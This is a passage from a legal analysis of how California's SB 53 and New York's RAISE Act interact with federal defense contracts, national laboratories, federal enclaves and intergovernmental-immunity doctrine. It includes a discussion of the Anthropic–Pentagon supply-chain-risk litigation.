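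The developer could also satisfy both the contract and SB 53 by changing its framework, which it may do at any time as long as it publishes any material change and a justification for it. It could add an exception for certain government customers and then remove the filter without breaking the framework. A court that took "strictly" to mean impossibility could therefore find no conflict. Publishing the exception would serve the purpose of SB 53 fairly well, since the public would learn that the developer no longer applies the safeguard to everyone. If the contract also forbade the developer to publish the exception, it could still rely on section 5(d).

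It is also unclear whether the word "discretionary" in the civilian draft's clause covers a refusal based on the developer's framework. A developer chooses what to put in its framework, but state law then requires it to comply. It could therefore argue that such a refusal is no longer discretionary, so the clause does not conflict with SB 53. The government would reply that the developer chose the framework's terms and can change them.

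The problem does not arise over harm that the military lawfully inflicts with a model, which a framework does not have to address.

### A contract with no term on disclosure or safeguards

SB 53 applies in full if the contract has no terms on these subjects. The general sensitivity of defense work and an agency's unstated preference for secrecy do not count as terms.

After signing a contract, an agency might write to the developer and ask it not to publish. The letter should displace the California law only if the contract gives the agency the power to issue such an instruction. Ordinary federal contracts usually give the government some power to direct changes, but the parties to an other-transaction agreement would have to negotiate it. Without that power, the letter is a request, and the developer remains free to obey the state law.

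A contract can also leave a duty with little practical effect without conflicting with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov's monitoring system records risk scores for users' prompts, but that Anthropic can't see either. Under such an arrangement, Anthropic might never discover an incident, in which case California's reporting deadline would never start and section 5(d) would not be at issue.

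### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented negotiation over these terms ended in court. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

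On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He told the company that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

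The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, compares them. Section 3252 concerns national security systems, while section 4713 covers a wider range of purchases involving information technology. The standard clause implementing section 4713 bars contractors from using the excluded company's products to perform a covered contract, even if they deliver none of those products to the government.

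Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the § 3252 designation. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process, and that the company did not meet the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, had supported the Pentagon in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

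The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more receptive to that concern. It had declined to suspend the § 4713 designation in April, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused the two uses, and it rejected the retaliation claim. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, criticized the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position.

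On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

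Neither court decided whether a state AI law applies to defense work. The cases concerned procurement statutes, free speech and due process. The disputed restrictions were in Anthropic's usage policy, which the California court described as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its frontier AI framework, but not its usage policy unless the developer makes that policy part of the framework. Anthropic could therefore have accepted the Pentagon's clause without breaking SB 53 if its framework did not commit it to those restrictions.

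The dispute shows how much the federal government can pressure a developer to change its safeguards. While the September ruling stands, a developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms can lose far more than the contract it was negotiating, because other contractors may have to stop using its products in their defense work. This gives the developer a strong reason to remove anything the Pentagon dislikes from its framework, which SB 53 allows if the developer publishes the change. Federal pressure can therefore weaken what the state law requires of a developer without displacing the law.

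This pressure has limits, and a developer whose model the military badly wants can probably keep some safeguards that a weaker company could not. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use its powers to keep the technology if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. The day after the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk, the official who wrote the supporting memo emailed the company that "we are very close here".

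### Sensible deference or a self-written exemption

Section 5(d) is defensible as sensible deference. Without it, a developer might have to choose between breaching a defense contract and paying a state penalty. California would then have to defend its law in a constitutional case about military procurement, a poor test case for a state. Federal customers also do some checking of their own. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the military deploys it. The exception is also narrow on its face, because it requires a strict conflict and a direct contract.

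The objection to section 5(d) of SB 53 is that the parties to a contract can write their own exemption. The contract term does not have to protect national security or replace the displaced California duty with a federal one, and nobody has to tell California about it. Other parts of SB 53 set stricter conditions. A developer may redact a published document for national security reasons only if the redaction is necessary, and must describe it as far as security permits. A developer that wants to follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's must declare this to the state.

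An agency also gives up very little by agreeing to a broad confidentiality clause, so a developer that wants one may get it easily. Tillipman objects more broadly to making military AI policy through contracts, which bind only the parties who sign them and were never meant to provide public accountability. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their agreement in a few days, and OpenAI announced amendments within days of a public backlash.

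The seriousness of the objection depends largely on what "strictly" means. If it means that a developer cannot comply with both the contract and the law, the parties can do little more than exempt the developer from publishing information about military models, which is a real but limited loss. If a looser inconsistency is enough, a standard "any lawful use" clause might suspend a developer's safety promises for its military customers without any public notice.

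A court might refuse to honor a contract term whose only purpose was to escape SB 53, although the statute gives no express basis for refusing. The attorney general would first have to learn of the term. A developer that relied on the term in court would presumably have to produce the contract, but the state may never have reason to sue. The legislature could remove much of the objection by requiring developers to tell the Office of Emergency Services, in confidence, which duties they think a federal contract has displaced.

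## Federal agencies, government laboratories and federal land

California could repeal section 5(d) of SB 53 at any time, but no state legislature can take away the federal government's separate protection under the Supremacy Clause. A state may not directly regulate federal activities unless Congress consents, even if the rule is sensible and applies to everyone else.

### Driver's licenses and air-pollution permits

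*Johnson v. Maryland* (1920) began when Maryland arrested a postal employee for driving a government mail truck to Washington without a state license, which required passing an examination and paying three dollars. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the state was making a federal employee stop work until a state officer found him competent, although it was the Post Office's job to decide that.

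Holmes did not give federal employees a general immunity from state law. He thought they might have to obey general rules that affect their work only incidentally, such as a rule about how to turn at a street corner, where the federal government had no rule of its own. On this reasoning, an Air Force engineer has to obey the speed limit on the way to a data center, but a state can't require the engineer to hold a state license to train AI models.

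Congress can consent to state regulation, but its consent must be "clear and unambiguous", the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Hancock v. Train* (1976). Kentucky had asked several Army bases, two power plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal corporation) and a federal uranium-enrichment plant at Paducah to apply for state air-pollution permits. The Clean Air Act already told federal facilities to comply with state "requirements respecting control and abatement of air pollution". The Court held that this phrase covered emission limits and compliance timetables but not permits, because Congress had not clearly required federal installations to ask a state official for permission to operate.

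Kentucky's practical argument also bears on the AI laws. The state said the permit process was how it compelled polluters to hand over data, and that the duty to meet its emission limits would be meaningless if it could not enforce them. The Court was not persuaded. The federal facilities had refused to apply for permits but had supplied the data or offered to, which shows that an agency can cooperate with a state without conceding that it must. Congress responded in 1977 by rewriting the provision to cover procedural requirements, expressly including permits, record-keeping and reporting.

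### An agency that trains a frontier model

If the Air Force trained a frontier model in California with its own staff and computers, it would probably not be a "person" under SB 53 as written, and so would have no duties under the law. If a court read that word broadly or the legislature changed it, the ban on direct regulation would still bar California from making the Air Force publish a framework, follow it or pay a penalty for departing from it. Those requirements would let the state supervise how a military service manages its own research.

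An incident report is a milder demand, because the Air Force could still train and use the model as it likes. But it would still be a state order to a federal agency about its official work, and nothing in *Hancock* suggests that states may compel information from agencies when they can't compel anything else. New York's disclosure statement and cost-sharing charge are even closer to the precedents because, like Maryland's driver's license, they combine a condition on operating with a fee.

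Congress could consent to state regulation of federal agencies, presumably in words like those it used in 1977, but no statute requires them to obey state AI laws. An agency could still voluntarily report a serious incident to California, as the Army gave Kentucky its emissions data.

This immunity belongs to the agency, and to its employees when they carry out its orders. It does not extend to a company that sold the agency a model.

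### Government-owned laboratories run by contractors

The harder case is a facility that the government owns but does not run. The Energy Department owns national laboratories that design nuclear weapons and operate some of the world's fastest computers, but contractors manage nearly all of these laboratories. If a contractor's employees train a frontier model on a government computer, it is unclear whether a state that regulates the training is regulating the contractor or the government.

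For taxes, the answer comes from *United States v. New Mexico* (1982). New Mexico taxed three companies that managed or maintained the government's atomic laboratories in the state. One, Sandia Corporation, did only federally sponsored research, charged no fee, and owned nothing except $1,000 in government bonds. The companies paid their bills from an account that held US Treasury money, and the government owned whatever they bought. Two years into the lawsuit, the government amended the contracts to call the companies its agents for certain purposes.

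The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the taxes. A contractor is immune only if it and the government "cannot realistically be viewed as separate entities", at least for the activity the state is taxing. These companies had private owners and ran their own daily operations. They bought goods in their own names, usually without asking the government first. They also had their own interests. For example, Sandia and its parent company, Western Electric, got free licenses to communications inventions made under the contract. The Court gave little weight to the new contract language because it did not want officials to change a constitutional boundary by rewording a contract. Congress could enact a wider immunity if contractors needed one.

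*Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) weighs against reading *New Mexico* to mean that a state can regulate a laboratory contractor like any other company. Esto Miller was a mechanic at a government-owned plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, that made nuclear fuel for the Navy. A private company, Goodyear Atomic, operated the plant. Miller broke his ankle when his glove caught on a bolt and he fell from a scaffold. Ohio's workers' compensation program paid him about $9,000. He then asked for the extra 15 to 50 percent that Ohio awards when an employer has broken a state safety rule, in this case a rule against projecting parts on scaffolds.

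The Court held that a federally owned facility performing a federal function is protected from direct state regulation even when a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly authorizes the regulation. It still allowed the extra award because a 1936 federal statute lets states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal premises as they do on private ones. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether the award was a form of regulation, but it observed that the company could ignore Ohio's safety rules and pay more when a worker was injured.

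Justice Byron White, in dissent, thought this freedom was not real because a penalty for breaking Ohio's more than 200 pages of detailed safety rules would pressure the plant to follow them all. The Justice Department, which sided with the company, pointed out that the contract already required compliance with the Energy Department's own scaffold standard.

Rubenstein correctly cites *Goodyear* as a case in which a state law reached a federal contractor, but that result depended on the permission Congress gave states in the 1936 statute. States have no such permission to regulate AI, so the first half of the decision matters more to a state attorney general considering an AI case against a laboratory. Courts also read the 1936 permission with some care. ENR's *High Court Nixes Expanded Workers Comp at Hanford Cleanup Site* reports that Washington State relied on it unsuccessfully to defend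 its Hanford compensation law.

### Separate companies doing federal work

The two decisions are compatible because a tax falls on the contractor, a separate company with its own interests, while a rule about how to operate the facility controls the government's work, whoever carries it out. A laboratory contractor can therefore owe state taxes on its receipts and still be free from state rules on how it conducts federal research.

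The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, drew this distinction in *The Boeing Company v. Raphael* (2014). Boeing was removing radioactive contamination for the Energy Department from a former nuclear research site near Los Angeles. California had ordered an unusually strict cleanup that would have made the land safe for people who grew all their own food on it. The state argued that Boeing could claim immunity only if it stood "in the government's shoes", a phrase from the tax cases. The court replied that those taxes had only raised contractors' costs, whereas California's law replaced the federal standards that Boeing's contract required it to meet. Boeing owned most of the site, so government ownership of the land may not be essential to immunity.

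In *Nwauzor v. The GEO Group, Inc* (2025), the same court reached a different result for a private immigration detention center in Tacoma, Washington. It let the state apply its minimum wage to detainees whom GEO, the company running the center, usually paid $1 a day. GEO ran the work program for its own profit, and its contract set a minimum payment but no maximum. The majority considered the center private, while the dissenting judge called it federal and compared it with state-run detention facilities. According to the docket of *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Nwauzor* (2026), GEO has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the decision, and the justices scheduled the petition for their conference on 13 November 2026. If they take the case, they could change how courts distinguish costs from control.

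A national laboratory looks more like the Portsmouth plant in *Goodyear* than GEO's Tacoma detention center, because the government owns it, decides its mission and directs the contractor's work. The Energy Department's standard laboratory contract requires contractors to obey applicable state law, and a similar term counted against GEO. But under *Goodyear*, consent to state regulation must come from Congress, and a state law that the Constitution bars from the laboratory is arguably not "applicable" there.

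### Applying the rules to the laboratories' AI work

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in California, has the hardware to train a frontier model. Its El Capitan supercomputer contains about 44,000 processors, each able to perform nearly 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI training uses. At a third of that speed, the whole machine could train a model requiring 10^26 operations in roughly 80 days. The laboratory uses El Capitan mainly for nuclear weapons research and would be reluctant to give it up for that long.

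If Livermore's contractor did train such a model for the Energy Department, it could be a "person" and a frontier developer, because it is a separate company under *New Mexico*. It might also be a large frontier developer, because the Court in that case treated the federal money that contractors received for salaries and other costs as their gross receipts, and Livermore's yearly budget is well over $500 million.

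*Goodyear* would nevertheless protect the training itself. A framework would govern how the laboratory does federal research, and California can't enforce one there without permission from Congress. The duties to publish and report are less clearly barred, because a state could argue that, like a tax, they burden the contractor without changing the research. But they are probably barred too. They would apply to the operation of the government's facility, not to a separate business of the contractor, and the Court in *Goodyear* saw no important difference between requiring a permit and ordering a facility to comply with state rules.

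Most of the laboratories' work with AI companies is different, because the company has already trained the model. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at three weapons laboratories. OpenAI keeps its duties under such an arrangement, because it developed the model in its own business and the laboratory is a customer. California can't tell Los Alamos how to use the model, but it can require OpenAI to have a framework that covers the model.

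Laboratory staff also test commercial models. In 2025, Anthropic described work with the Energy Department's nuclear security agency on a tool that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Giving a federal laboratory or a private firm access to a model mainly for such testing does not count as deployment.

Joint training would be the hardest arrangement to classify. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to build a platform for scientific AI under the Genesis Mission, and the next month the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Suppose a company and a laboratory train a model together on government computers, and the company may sell the result. The right to sell suggests that the company is also pursuing its own business, much as Sandia's parent did by keeping licenses to inventions. A state could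 probably regulate the company's commercial version but not the laboratory's version or the laboratory's share of the research. If the company has no rights in the model and its engineers work under the laboratory's direction, the project looks much more like federal work at a federal facility.

### Federal enclaves

State authority can also depend on location. The Constitution gives Congress exclusive lawmaking power over land bought with the state legislature's consent for forts, arsenals, dockyards and "other needful Buildings". On such an enclave, state laws in force when the state ceded the land generally continue until Congress changes them, but later state laws apply only if Congress allows them. Nearly every such cession predates the state AI laws.

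Whether a state law applies on federal land can depend on whether the law is older than the transfer of the land. In 1940, the U.S. Supreme Court applied a New York rule about planking on building sites to a contractor constructing a federal post office, because the rule predated the transfer. In 1943, the Court refused to let California penalize a dairy for selling milk below the state's minimum price at Moffett Field, a military airfield south of San Francisco. On the same day, it let Pennsylvania enforce its milk prices against a dairy that supplied an Army camp, because the state had kept its authority over the camp's land.

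Congress has allowed some newer state laws to apply on federal enclaves. In 1928 it allowed state law to govern lawsuits over deaths and injuries there. After the Supreme Court held in 1934 that state workers' compensation laws did not apply in areas of exclusive federal jurisdiction, Congress let states apply them there through the 1936 statute that later helped Miller. Neither statute covers rules about publishing safety documents.

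Many federal sites are not enclaves. According to the GAO, Congress's audit agency, a state that has neither consented nor ceded its authority keeps jurisdiction over federal land until Congress legislates for that land specifically. Under a federal statute in force since 1940, the government is also presumed not to have accepted jurisdiction over newly acquired land unless an official formally accepts it. The Portsmouth plant in *Goodyear* was federal property but not an enclave. A single base can include parcels with different histories, so whether land is an enclave depends on the records for each parcel.

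### AI data centers on federal land

The federal government began offering land for private AI data centers in 2025. That April, the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites, including Los Alamos, Sandia, Portsmouth and Brookhaven in New York. In July it chose the first four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and Paducah, the plant at issue in *Hancock*. In October, the Air Force invited companies to lease land at five bases, including Edwards Air Force Base in California.

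Federal ownership of the land does not make a private data center a federal facility. *New Mexico* describes a line of cases in which states could tax companies for using government property in their own commercial activities. A company that leases land, installs its own computers and trains a model for the public is doing its own business, so *Goodyear* would not protect it. If the lease reserved a tenth of the computing power for the Air Force, the Air Force's use of that tenth would still be federal work.

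A company would therefore have to rely on the enclave rule. Suppose a San Francisco company trains a frontier model entirely at a data center at Edwards, on a parcel that is an enclave. It could argue from the Moffett Field case that California may not use its power over a business outside the enclave to punish what the business does inside. But in that case California was punishing a dairy for a sale it made in the enclave. SB 53 neither forbids training a model nor charges a fee for it, and the company would carry out most of its duties under the law in San Francisco. Training in Texas counts toward the 10^26-operation threshold, and there is no obvious reason training in an enclave should not.

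| Duty under SB 53 | Where the company performs it | Does the enclave displace it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write and publish a framework | San Francisco | No |
| Publish a transparency report | San Francisco | No |
| Send the state risk summaries | San Francisco | No |
| Report a critical safety incident | San Francisco, even if the incident happened at the data center | Probably not |
| Follow the framework's promises about security at the data center | The data center | Possibly |
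| Respect employees' right to report dangers | Where the employee works | Possibly, for staff at the data center |

The last two duties give the company its best arguments. If its framework promises armed guards around the computers that hold the model's weights and it never hires them, California would be penalizing a failure inside the enclave. The state could reply that San Francisco is where the company made the promise and decided not to keep it. Federal courts have also dismissed several California employment claims by people who worked in federal enclaves, because the state law in question was newer than the enclave. An engineer at the data center might therefore lack SB 53's protection against retaliation, while a colleague at headquarters who worked on the same model would have it.

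## How far a state may regulate private defense contractors

A private company that trains AI models as its own business cannot claim the immunity of a federal agency or a government-owned laboratory. It can still argue that a state law discriminates against firms that work for the federal government. If the law treats every firm alike, the company can argue that the state is overruling a decision that belongs to the federal government. Courts broadly agree on the rule against discrimination, but they disagree sharply about how far neutral laws may interfere with federal work.

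### Liquor for air bases and illness at Hanford

The closest precedent for a state disclosure duty probably concerns liquor. In the 1980s, two Air Force bases in North Dakota could buy alcohol directly from out-of-state suppliers, and the state feared that some would reach the civilian market. It required the suppliers to file monthly reports on their shipments and to label each bottle bound for a base as meant for consumption there. Judge Thomas Ambro, dissenting in the Third Circuit's *CoreCivic, Inc. v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025), recounts that five of six suppliers stopped selling to one base because of the labels, and that the sixth raised its prices by up to $20.50 a case.

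The Supreme Court upheld both rules in *North Dakota v. United States* (1990). All nine justices accepted the reporting rule, but they split five to four over the labels, and the five disagreed on the reasons. Four of the five thought that a neutral rule for suppliers does not regulate the government, even if it raises the government's purchasing costs. They also saw no discrimination, although only sales to the bases required labels, because the system as a whole favored the military. Civilian retailers had to buy from licensed wholesalers in the state, while the military could also buy from outside suppliers.

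A developer's incident report resembles the suppliers' monthly report in that a private seller tells the state about goods it supplies to the military, and the military remains free to use them as it likes. Liquor shipments were not secret, however, which is an important difference for classified models. The case also suggests that a developer can't prove discrimination by pointing to one unfavorable clause if the rest of the law treats federal work generously.

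In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Hanford case, the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law for discriminating against federal contractors. The law made it easier to prove that an illness came from work, but only for employees of federal contractors at the Hanford site. State employees and the staff of a private waste company also worked there but were not covered. Shortly before oral argument, Washington replaced the law with one that also covered other workers exposed to radioactive waste. The Court did not rule on the new version, but the change shows how a state can keep most of a policy by basing coverage on the danger instead of the employer.

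SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier developer by the computing power it uses and a large one by its revenue, regardless of who its customers are. A developer that sells only to the Pentagon therefore has the same duties as one that sells only to hospitals. Several of the few companies above the thresholds do work for the military, but this overlap isn't discrimination, because their military work isn't why the laws cover them. Where the laws mention federal work, they favor it, through the exclusion for lawful federal activity and California's clause on federal contracts.

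A later regulation could still discriminate. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets the new state office consider additional reporting requirements. If the office demanded extra reports only about military models, it would repeat the mistake California made when it ordered state reviews of the care and due process given to immigration detainees and the circumstances of their arrest. The Ninth Circuit ruled against these reviews in 2019 because, as it later explained, they burdened "federal operations, and only federal operations".

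### New York's exemptions for universities and Empire AI

Section 1426 of the RAISE Act gives contractors a better argument. In the text published by the New York State Senate, it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of universities and research institutes that the state helped found and fund, and doesn't limit that exemption to research. Private organizations that do research for the federal government get no matching exemption.

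In *Phillips Chemical Co. v. Dumas Independent School District* (1960), the Supreme Court considered a similar imbalance. Phillips leased federal property in Texas, where it made ammonia for commercial sale, and the local school district taxed it on the full value of the property. A company with the same kind of lease from the state would have owed nothing, because the state could end the lease early. The Court held the tax invalid because Texas could treat tenants of public land differently from private landowners, but could not treat the federal government's tenants worse than its own.

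*Dawson v. Steager* (2019) applied the same principle to pensions. West Virginia taxed the pension of a retired US marshal but exempted those of certain state law enforcement officers. The Supreme Court found no significant difference between the marshal's former duties and those of the exempt officers. It gave no weight to the state's argument that the exemption helped only a small group.

The university exemption should survive this test. It doesn't depend on who pays for the research, so a Cornell team that trains a model with a Pentagon grant is as exempt as a team with state money. The exemption even seems to cover West Point, which is an accredited college in New York. A university from another state that did the same research in New York would not be exempt, but its complaint would be that New York favors its own institutions, not that the state discriminates against the federal government.

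The exemption for Empire AI is harder to defend. Compare it with Brookhaven Science Associates, the private company that runs Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island for the Energy Department. If each trained a frontier model for scientists, the text of the RAISE Act would impose duties on Brookhaven's operator and none on Empire AI. (The operator probably has a separate defense because it runs a government laboratory.)

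Whether the Act discriminates against federal contractors depends largely on Empire AI's legal status. If a court considers it part of the state government, its federal counterpart is a federal agency, which the Act also does not regulate. If it is a private organization that works with the state, its counterpart is a private organization that works with the federal government, which the Act treats worse. In *Nwauzor*, the case about wages at the Tacoma detention center, the Ninth Circuit majority insisted on comparing private companies that work for the state with those that work for the federal government. The contractor lost under that method, but the same method could help a contractor in New York.

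New York could reply that Empire AI serves academics, whereas a large frontier developer is a business with more than $500 million in revenue. Such a difference can justify unequal treatment if the state uses it to decide who is exempt. But New York exempted Empire AI by name rather than exempting every nonprofit that provides computing for research, which makes the justification look like an afterthought.

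An ordinary defense developer would probably still lose, because a company that sells models to both the Pentagon and the public is much more like the other companies the Act covers than like Empire AI. Winning might not help it much, because the Act has a severability clause, so a court could strike out the exemption and leave the developer's duties unchanged.

### The charge for New York's new office

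The RAISE Act divides the cost of administering it among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares". A defense contractor may pass its share on to the Pentagon in its prices, but under the Supreme Court's tax cases, a neutral charge on a contractor is not invalid just because the government ends up paying it.

*Phillips* would matter if New York exempted its own contractors from a charge that federal contractors had to pay. Suppose the office costs $12 million a year and six developers each pay $2 million. If New York excused one of them because it worked for the state, the other five would each pay $2.4 million. A federal contractor among them could object to the extra $400,000.

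Empire AI's exemption probably has no such effect, since the charge applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a research consortium is unlikely to earn that much. Some New York universities do, and one that trained a frontier model for academic research would not owe the charge, but neither would a university doing the same research for the Pentagon. The Act does not specify how the office should calculate the shares. A formula based on total revenue would be neutral, but one that counted revenue from federal contracts and not from state contracts would not be.

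### When a neutral law overrides a federal decision

A state law can be invalid even if it passes the discrimination test. In the 1950s, the construction company Leslie Miller won a contract to build facilities at an Air Force base in Arkansas. Arkansas fined the company for starting work without the license it required of every contractor. Federal law already set standards for choosing a responsible bidder, and the state's licensing board would have judged much the same qualities. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the license requirement gave Arkansas a "virtual power of review" over the federal choice.

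Two years later, the Court rejected a California rule that required carriers to get the state's approval before giving the federal government reduced shipping rates. According to the Third Circuit, a military officer testified that such rules would create an administrative morass in which the armed forces would never win the war.

The Ninth Circuit went further in *Boeing v. Movassaghi* (2014), which concerned Boeing's cleanup of a former nuclear research site. California was setting a stricter standard for the work itself, rather than choosing the contractor or approving the deal. The court held that a state may not regulate what federal contractors have to do under their contracts or how they do it.

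Read literally, the rule in *Boeing* would protect contractors from many ordinary state laws. A builder at an air base, for example, has to follow state scaffolding rules, which govern how the work is done. The Supreme Court upheld a similar New York rule on planking in the 1940 post office case. *Boeing* is easier to reconcile with that decision if its rule applies only where the state replaces a standard that the federal government has set. A state does not override a federal decision by adding a requirement on a point the federal government left open.

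Judges also disagree about the legal basis of the licensing and shipping cases. The four justices in *North Dakota* treated them as preemption cases, in which state law gave way because it conflicted with federal purchasing rules. The Third and Ninth Circuits think the cases rest partly on intergovernmental immunity, which can apply even when no federal statute conflicts with the state law.

Whether *Leslie Miller* is about preemption or immunity matters for AI contracts because the Pentagon often buys AI through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from the main purchasing rulebook. If the case is about preemption, a developer with such an agreement has to find another federal rule that conflicts with the state law. If it is about immunity, the developer only has to show that the state is overriding the Pentagon's choice.

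### Bans on private detention centers

The broadest modern decisions in favor of contractors concern immigration detention. In 2019, California banned private detention facilities, with a temporary exception for existing contracts. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relied almost entirely on such facilities there and could use only 220 beds under agreements with local governments. In *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit ruled 8–3 that the ban probably violated the Supremacy Clause. The majority accepted that states can impose many laws on contractors that they could not impose on the government. But the ban would have forced ICE either to leave California or to change its whole approach to detention there, which the majority considered state control of a federal operation.

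New Jersey's law banned new, renewed or extended contracts for immigration detention. CoreCivic, which ran a private detention center in Elizabeth, challenged the law and won 2–1 in the Third Circuit. The state argued that it was regulating only the companies that sold detention services, not the federal government that bought them. Judge Stephanos Bibas wrote for the majority that only the federal government buys private immigration detention, so a ban on selling it was in substance a ban on buying it. He also relied on the law's practical effects, since ICE considered the Elizabeth center critical to its operations and the alternative was more than 250 miles away in Pennsylvania.

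Bibas warned that New Jersey's theory would endanger national defense. At oral argument, the state had conceded that under its theory all fifty states could forbid contractors to build weapons for the federal military. The objection is powerful because it is hard to believe that the Constitution would leave the military without suppliers until Congress passed a statute.

Under these decisions, a state law that forbade AI companies to supply models for autonomous weapons would probably be invalid. The federal government is almost the only lawful buyer of such systems in the United States, and the state would be closing that market to it. By contrast, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not forbid any kind of contract, and most customers for the models they cover are private. The Third Circuit expressly left open how to treat neutral conditions on contracts, or burdens that do not substantially interfere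 with federal operations.

### The detention-wage case and what followed

*Nwauzor* shows that a contractor doing sensitive federal work may have to bear substantial costs imposed by state law. A jury awarded detainees at GEO's Tacoma center about $17.3 million in unpaid minimum wages for roughly seven years of work, or just under $2.5 million a year. The Ninth Circuit noted that GEO's gross profit from the center was at least $18.6 million a year, so the company could have paid the wages and remained comfortably profitable.

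The terms of GEO's contract mattered as much as the money. They left GEO free to pay more and required it to obey state labor laws, following the strictest standard where standards conflicted. The majority concluded that Washington State had not overruled any federal decision. AI contracts may contain similar terms, since the government's standard clause for commercial purchases has long required the seller to obey applicable state laws. That would weaken a developer's claim that the Pentagon had excused it from SB 53 if it had sold an unchanged commercial model under the clause.

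The majority's reasoning in *Nwauzor* was weakest on whether Washington discriminated against a federal contractor. Washington did not apply its minimum wage to people held in its own institutions. The majority answered that the wage would apply to a private company running a detention center for the state, but no such company existed. New York and California are in a stronger position because many technology companies sell to state governments, and the AI laws would treat a frontier developer that does so the same as one that sells to the Pentagon.

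The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Nwauzor* in August 2025. Some dissenting judges warned that the decision would let a state impair any federal policy as long as it regulated contractors rather than the government. Six days later, a Ninth Circuit panel in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Inslee* (2025) lifted a preliminary order that had blocked parts of another Washington law, which covers health and safety in private detention centers. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, who wrote the *Newsom* opinion, sat on that panel, so she may not have regarded *Newsom* as a threat to ordinary inspections.

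GEO asked the Supreme Court to review both decisions. It argued in its petition in the wage case (GEO Group, 2026) that three other federal appeals courts had taken the opposite view of immunity and preemption. The detainees' lawyers, in the *Nwauzor Brief in Opposition* (2026), denied that the courts disagreed about the standard for immunity. The solicitor general, the federal government's top Supreme Court lawyer, sided with GEO. On 7 December 2026 the justices declined to hear either appeal and gave no reasons, according to IANS's *US top court leaves detainee pay ruling intact* (2026).

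Declining an appeal is not a ruling that the lower court was right. But *Nwauzor* still binds federal trial courts in California, as do *Newsom* and *Boeing*. None of these decisions binds federal courts in New York, which follow the Second Circuit. According to the Third Circuit, the Second Circuit reasoned in 1985 that enforcing a local permit requirement against federal contractors had the same effect as enforcing it against the government. So a federal contractor in New York may have a somewhat better chance than one in California of defeating a requirement that works like a permit.

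### Rubenstein's case for broad state authority

Rubenstein argues that *Newsom* and *CoreCivic* extended immunity too far. In his view, the Supreme Court generally allows neutral state laws even if they burden federal work substantially, and Congress can pass a law to remove a burden that becomes intolerable. Judges who remove such burdens themselves have to decide how much interference is too much without instructions from Congress.

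Ambro's dissent shows how difficult it can be to tell a burden from a ban. He imagined New Jersey taxing private immigration detention per detainee instead of banning it. A small tax would be an ordinary burden, and a large enough one would close every center, but the majority gave no way to tell where a tax becomes a ban. The federal government's lawyer admitted at oral argument that this would create "difficult line-drawing problems".

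An AI law could present the same problem if it required an outside audit before each deployment. A two-week audit would look like an ordinary business burden, but a two-year audit would keep new models from the military for longer than most models stay current. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an audit before deployment, so a court does not yet have to decide how much delay a state may impose.

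Rubenstein also objects to the Third Circuit's attention to New Jersey's motives. The state's law openly said it was meant to prevent detention contracts, but legislators vote for a bill for many reasons, and the Supreme Court in *Dawson* focused on how a state treated people, not why. A search for hostile motives would probably do little harm to the RAISE Act anyway, because its findings are about catastrophic risk and public information and do not express opposition to military AI.

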